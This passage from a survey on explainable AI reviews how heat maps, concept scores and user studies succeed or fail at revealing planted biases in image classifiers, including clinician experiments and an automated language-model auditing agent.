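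Hair length may be only part of the explanation, because reliance on it fell by less than a third compared with ordinary training, while the group gap fell by almost three quarters. MFD trained with edited images did about as well as Jung and colleagues' method on CelebA, with a group gap of 14.4 points, a counterfactual disparity of 3.9% and slightly higher accuracy. The evidence for their method is stronger on LFW, where its counterfactual disparity was 7.9%, compared with 19.4% for MFD with edited images.

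### Heat maps of biased and debiased classifiers

Heat maps offer another way to check why a classifier gets a particular group score. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, point out that a bird classifier could do badly on landbirds over water for different reasons. It might use the whole background, it might use only a ship, or it might use the bird but have trouble because landbirds over water are more often in flight. Worst-group accuracy could be the same in all three cases, though each needs a different correction.

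They measure how closely a Grad-CAM map M₁ matches another map or an outline M₂. After scaling each so that its values add up to 1, they compute

Σ M₁M₂ / Σ [(M₁ + M₂)/2]²,

with both sums over the pixels. The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. On Waterbirds, they varied the share of training birds on the matching background from 50% to 100% and trained 20 networks at each level. Worst-group accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.21, and the match between the heat map and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Serianni and colleagues say that the two declines are almost exactly proportional, but worst-group accuracy fell by 74% and the match by 42%. The measures agree on the direction, not on the amount.

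In CelebA, blond hair and wavy hair have similar correlations with the "Male" label, but the heat map for blond hair was closer to the one for "Male" than the heat map for wavy hair was. Serianni and colleagues suggest that an unlabelled attribute is responsible for this difference. As they acknowledge, a heat map shows only where a network responds, so two attributes can have overlapping maps even if the network uses colour for one and shape for the other.

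Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness for the Right Reasons*, compare heat maps before and after debiasing. They trained networks to detect smiles in CelebA, using training sets in which the correlation between smiling and wearing a necktie ranged from 0 to 0.8. A necktie served as the protected attribute because it has a definite location. The researchers drew a rectangle R around that area and measured its share of the map's total relevance:

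Σ over R of p_ij / Σ over the whole image of p_ij,

where p_ij is the relevance of a pixel to the prediction. They also recorded how much the average relevance inside the rectangle fell after debiasing.

Most debiasing methods reduced the equalized odds disparity. Two of them use CAVs to suppress the network's response to neckties. These two reduced both the disparity and the relevance of the necktie area, even though they don't optimise any fairness metric. *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, a workshop paper on the same experiments, reports that both methods also lowered accuracy. Adversarial training also shifted relevance away from the necktie.

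Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that debiasing methods that improve fairness metrics also reduce relevance in the protected area, and vice versa, but the evidence is limited because they compared only five methods. The calculation could also mislead if it keeps the sign of the relevance. In smiling people with neckties, the necktie had strongly negative relevance, meaning that it counted against a smile. A network that stopped using the necktie this way would show higher relevance there and appear to have become more biased. The approach also can't be applied to sex or age, which have no single location in a photograph.

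Threshold optimisation, one of the five methods, is an exception to their conclusion. It adjusts the cut-off at which a score counts as a smile and doesn't change the network, so any improvement in equalized odds leaves the heat maps and what the network relies on unchanged. If the cut-offs differ between people with and without neckties, as they can in the method by Hardt and colleagues on which this one is based, the necktie affects the final decision through both the network's score and the cut-off that compensates for it. The complete system then works like the invented classifier that offsets hair with sex. It can satisfy equalized odds on the audit set while the label of an individual smiling man still depends on whether he is wearing a necktie.

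## Whether people can detect bias from explanations

A heat map or a list of concept scores helps an auditor only if the auditor draws the right conclusion from it. Tong and Kagal already knew that gender might matter when they interpreted the heat maps of their doctor-nurse classifiers, but an auditor given an unfamiliar classifier may not know which bias to look for. User studies test whether a person given an explanation finds the bias, names it correctly and avoids reporting bias in an unbiased classifier. This task is harder than rating edited faces or choosing an explanation with at most 32 concepts.

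### What a sound test needs

Experimenters have to know the right answer, so they plant the bias themselves, for example by adding a mark to the training images of one class. They must also check that the network learned to use the mark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, check this with a spurious score. For a mark c that accompanies class j, the score is

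P(f(x with c added) = j | f(x) ≠ j),

which is the share of images outside class j that the network moves into it when the researchers add the mark. They counted a network as biased if the score was above 0.85, and as clean if the scores for every mark and class were below 0.1.

The clean network reveals whether participants can tell the difference or are merely suspicious. If 70% of participants reject a biased doctor-nurse classifier, the explanation looks effective, but if 60% also reject a clean one, it has hardly helped. A simple measure of detection is

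P(reject | biased) − P(reject | clean),

which is 10 percentage points in this case. People can also reject a biased classifier for the wrong reason, such as the lighting in the photographs, so a study should ask them what they think is wrong.

Another group should see the images and predictions without any explanation, because people can sometimes spot a bias from these alone. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) points out that Twitter users discovered this way that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) added a third group, which saw heat maps of visually striking areas that were unrelated to the classifier. If these maps had helped, it would have been because people looked at the pictures more carefully.

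Participants should also not know which bias to look for. Even asking them "Does this classifier rely on gender?" reveals which attribute to check, and identifying that attribute is part of an auditor's work.

### Wolves in the snow

The best-known demonstration is in "Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. The paper describes a classifier trained on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

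The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They looked at ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier was wrong about a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same predictions with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each photograph that had contributed most to the prediction, and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

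| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is too large to be due to chance, but LIME may not account for all of it. The same students answered before and after seeing the explanations, and no control group answered twice without them. The study also didn't include an unbiased classifier, so it can't show how many students would have distrusted one.

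Snow is also an easy bias to find. It fills much of the picture, people can name it, and it is clearly not part of a wolf. Both mistakes pointed to it, and 44% of the students had mentioned it before they saw any explanation.

Colin and colleagues repeated the test with separate groups and a different task. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones without seeing explanations, and did this three times. Half of the photographs showed mistakes, so knowing wolves from huskies was no help. The measure of an explanation's usefulness is

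utility = (accuracy after training with explanations) / (accuracy after training without them).

This experiment had 242 participants. Those who trained without explanations predicted the output correctly 62% of the time on average. With Grad-CAM, the average was 82%, a utility of 1.34. Two of the five other heat-map methods, Occlusion and SmoothGrad, also gave statistically significant improvements. The unrelated heat maps gave a utility of 0.95, so extra attention does not explain the benefit. This is better evidence than the original study provided that heat maps can expose a bias towards the background.

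The benefit disappeared when the classes looked more alike. With a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused red foxes with kit foxes, none of the six methods helped, and people who trained with Grad-CAM did slightly worse than those who saw only predictions. Serianni and colleagues acknowledged that a heat map shows only where a network responds, and Colin and colleagues suggest that this limitation is the cause. In support, they found that heat maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar.

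Colin and colleagues also checked whether more faithful explanations were more useful. They measured faithfulness by how far the class score falls after removing the pixels that a method ranks highest. The relation was weak and, if anything, negative. They tested only six methods, too few to establish a general rule, but the result means that a faithful explanation can still be useless to the person reading it.

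### With and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues studied people who didn't know which signal to suspect. Their 200 participants assessed dog-breed classifiers, some biased and some unbiased, with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad made heat maps by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. TCAV gave scores for named concepts. The third listed the training images that most influenced the result, estimated by how much the network's loss on the test image would change if a training image had more weight. A control group saw only predictions.

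The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Both groups then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Biased, no warning | Biased, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
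| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group's median rating for the biased classifier fell below the midpoint when participants had no warning, and only the TCAV group's did when they had one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the signal is unknown, and that only TCAV works when it is known and visible.

The ratings are slightly more favourable to the explanations. Among people without a warning, all three explanations lowered the rating of the biased classifier from 4 to 3, each a statistically significant difference from the control group. The influential training images also lowered the rating of the clean classifier, so they made people more suspicious in general. But with SmoothGrad and TCAV, people rated the clean classifier one point higher than the biased one, so they had noticed something, though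 not enough to reject the biased classifier.

The warning did not widen that gap. In the TCAV group, it lowered the median rating of both classifiers by one point, so it may have made people stricter without making them better at telling the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to rule out a smaller improvement. In the control group, people who were warned rated the biased classifier above the clean one, which suggests that a warning doesn't help much unless people also have a way to find the bias.

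A rating also can't show whether a participant found the bias. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a classifier fit for use even though they knew it was biased, so some of the ratings of 3 may come from participants who noticed the signal and thought it tolerable. Most participants also weren't specialists. The 200 included 30 machine-learning researchers and 21 practitioners, while 52 had no familiarity with the subject.

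Measurements without participants help explain the results. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class in each of three datasets: hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts. But for the hand X-rays, an auditor who tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, would have seen no significant difference between the biased and clean networks.

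The problem with heat maps was false alarms. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a structural similarity index on which identical pictures score 1. For dogs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not, so a person who saw the tag light up could not tell whether the network used it. When the signal was a blurred background, maps from biased networks barely showed it, scoring between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three datasets.

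### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations may contain evidence of a bias even if people fail to notice it. They replaced the human reader with a second network. For each planted mark, they trained 100 biased and 100 clean classifiers. They trained the second network on explanations from 70 classifiers of each kind, and it then predicted, from one explanation at a time, whether the remaining 60 were biased.

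If the second network is good enough, its average loss in bits approaches

1 − D(explanations from biased classifiers, explanations from clean classifiers),

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In practice the second network was rarely that good, so the researchers report its accuracy instead. Guessing gives 50%.

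| Explanation | Flat shapes: square, stripe, noise | 3D shapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 79.9%, 83.1%, 71.7% | 100%, 99.6%, 98.7% |
| Influential training images | 88.7%, 88.1%, 79.5% | 67.5%, 86.7%, 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5%, 70.7%, 74.4% | 59.5%, 72.0%, 56.9% |

On the 3D shapes, heat maps revealed the biased classifiers at least 98% of the time, even for images that lacked the mark and were outside the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that a person might use to detect the bias.

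They also fairly object to the similarity measures in the earlier study. When they applied one of these measures to invented heat maps, ideal maps scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. But this objection doesn't affect the ratings from the 200 participants.

High scores also do not mean that an auditor could detect an unknown bias. The second network learned from 140 classifiers already labelled as biased or clean, with the same bias it later had to detect. An auditor with one unfamiliar classifier has no such collection. The second network also does not identify the bias. It might recognise some other trace of training on altered images, which would explain how it succeeded where the mark was absent. The scores establish that the explanations differ, but someone still has to turn that difference into a form people can read.

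### Peeky and Stretchy

Sixt and colleagues compared explanations with a simple alternative, showing people images sorted by the classifier's score. They invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, so that nobody would have prior beliefs about them. One pair of legs points inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. When the legs are too close to the middle to tell the animals apart, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also correlates with the class, but only when the legs already show which animal it is.

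The researchers could change one attribute of a picture at a time and measure how much the classifier relied on each. Changing the colour altered 7.1% of labels and consistently pushed the score in one direction. Changing the background colour altered 2.6% of labels and pushed the score in no consistent direction, and the researchers counted it as irrelevant.

Each of 240 participants saw one of three displays. The baseline was a grid of 50 images in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. The second display showed counterfactual images from an invertible network, which can turn its internal features back into a picture. Changing the feature vector z to z + αw, where w is the final layer's weights, gives a picture with a higher or lower score, depending on the sign of α. The third display showed concepts found by matrix factorization, each with five example images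 and highlighted regions. Participants marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant. The researchers removed careless answers, which left 192 participants.

| Correct answers | Image grid | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
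| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, the counterfactual images were not significantly better than the grid. They helped people find the colour bias but also caused more false alarms about the background. The generated backgrounds changed very slightly along with the relevant attributes, and of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background mattered. An edit that is nearly perfect by a numerical measure can therefore mislead a careful viewer.

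People did worse with the concept display than the 50% expected from guessing. They called the background relevant 81% of the time and the legs only 46%, so the display misled them. Many had expected the highlighting to cover all of a relevant feature and nothing else, but it often covered the whole animal. These particular concepts may be part of the problem, since their correlations with the classifier's score were only 0.21 to 0.34. The result counts more against highlighted regions than against concepts in general, because a highlighted region can't separate an animal's colour from its shape.

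Participants' ideas about bias also mattered. Some reasoned that colour could not be relevant because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most of them missed the colour bias, while participants who thought in terms of probabilities did better. An auditor who ruled out gender bias because the classifier had labelled some women as doctors would be making the same mistake.

### Clinicians and biased models

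Expertise does not seem to protect specialists from being misled by a biased model, even when they see an explanation. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and others at the University of Michigan with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They then saw a model's assessment, and half of them also saw a heat map.

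Each clinician saw three patients with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

| Change from 73.0% accuracy without a model | No heat map | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
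| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped a little, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave part of the harm. The task also made bias hard to find, because a heat map over the bones makes sense only to someone who thinks of age, and three patients are too few to reveal a pattern.

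In smaller studies, too, doctors didn't reliably catch a model's errors. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians. Of these, 88% thought it important that AI explains its diagnosis, but across all the kinds of explanation tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

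Neither of these studies tested for a planted bias. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), senior radiologists named bias in the training data as a main concern, but the paper leaves to future work whether explanations can reveal it.

### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people different jobs, and success at one does not imply success at another.

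| Experiment | What participants had to do | Comparison without explanations | Check for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves, 2016 | Say if they trust it and how it decides | Same people, beforehand | None |
| Colin and colleagues | Predict the classifier's output | Separate group | None |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Recommend it or not | Separate group | Clean classifier |
| Sixt and colleagues | Judge five named attributes | Separate group | Irrelevant attributes |
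| Michigan clinicians | Diagnose a patient | Separate group | Accurate model |

Asking participants to predict the classifier's output is a good test of whether they have noticed a strong bias, but it works poorly when the bias is weak. If gender changes the label of one doctor in twenty, a person who understands this perfectly will predict at most five percentage points better than someone who doesn't. Asking participants whether named attributes matter is more sensitive, but someone who says that colour matters might never have thought of it without the list.

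Whether people recommend a model depends on how persuasive the explanation is as well as on what they detect. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether explanations with three levels of what it calls "trust junk" could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful. As the title indicates, they could. A study that measured only trust or satisfaction would have counted those explanations as a success.

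People can miss a bias even when the feature behind it is easy to see. Snow and a hospital tag are easier to spot than a slight blur. But the colour of the block animals was also easy to see, and two fifths of the people with the image grid still missed the colour bias, because colour predicted the class only when the legs were ambiguous. Gender bias in a doctor-nurse classifier could be similar. If gender affects only close cases, the pattern in the errors would be hard to notice, even though the people in the photographs are clearly visible.

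People's stereotypes could also affect the results. A participant who expects classifiers to associate doctors with men might report that bias in an unbiased network and overlook a network that favours women. Sixt and colleagues used imaginary animals to avoid prior knowledge, and Colin and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect predictions so that prior knowledge would not help. These are good controls for studying explanations, but they don't show how much expectations distort a real audit for gender or race bias. Planting the same bias in both directions would measure this directly.

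### Language models as inspectors

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, did plant biases in both directions, but they used a language model rather than people to look for them. Their agent, SAIA, receives a classifier and a target such as "apron". It proposes an attribute that might matter, generates or edits images to test it, and revises the proposal based on the scores. After reaching a conclusion, it generates new images that should score high and others that should score low. If the scores don't separate as expected, it starts another round, up to ten in total.

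To test SAIA, the researchers built 130 classifiers that each rely on a known attribute. Each classifier combines an object detector with an attribute detector and lowers the score when the attribute is absent. For example, one responds to aprons mainly when women wear them, and another mainly when men do. SAIA's descriptions predicted the classifiers' behaviour better than those of agents that did not check their own conclusions. A second language model compared the descriptions with the true reliance. When the reliance was strong, it rated SAIA's as more accurate about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were even.

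SAIA did less well on classifiers that reversed a common association, such as the one that favoured men in aprons. Li and colleagues think this is probably because of the language model's own priors. More rounds of checking improved the results but did not remove the difference. When a classifier was biased towards two attributes, SAIA identified both in four of five classifiers that required the two together, but in only one of five where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one.

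These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now well behind newer models, so they probably understate what such an agent can do now. All 130 classifiers in the benchmark have a planted reliance, so the tests can't show how often SAIA would report a bias in a classifier that has none, whatever model it uses. Its check on new images offers some protection, since a nonexistent bias should fail to separate the scores, but an image generator that changes several things at once could make a false conclusion pass.

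SAIA also reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether such reliance is harmful. Missing people who cross elsewhere would plainly be harmful in a system meant to stop a car.

*DEXTER* (2025), another automated tool, generates pictures and text for people to inspect that describe what a classifier responds to. For the class "dog sled", none of the five most important features it examined included a sled. In its user study, 100 online participants judged how well the pictures matched the classifier's attention. The study didn't test whether people could find a planted bias, so it doesn't show that an auditor would reach the right conclusion from the pictures.
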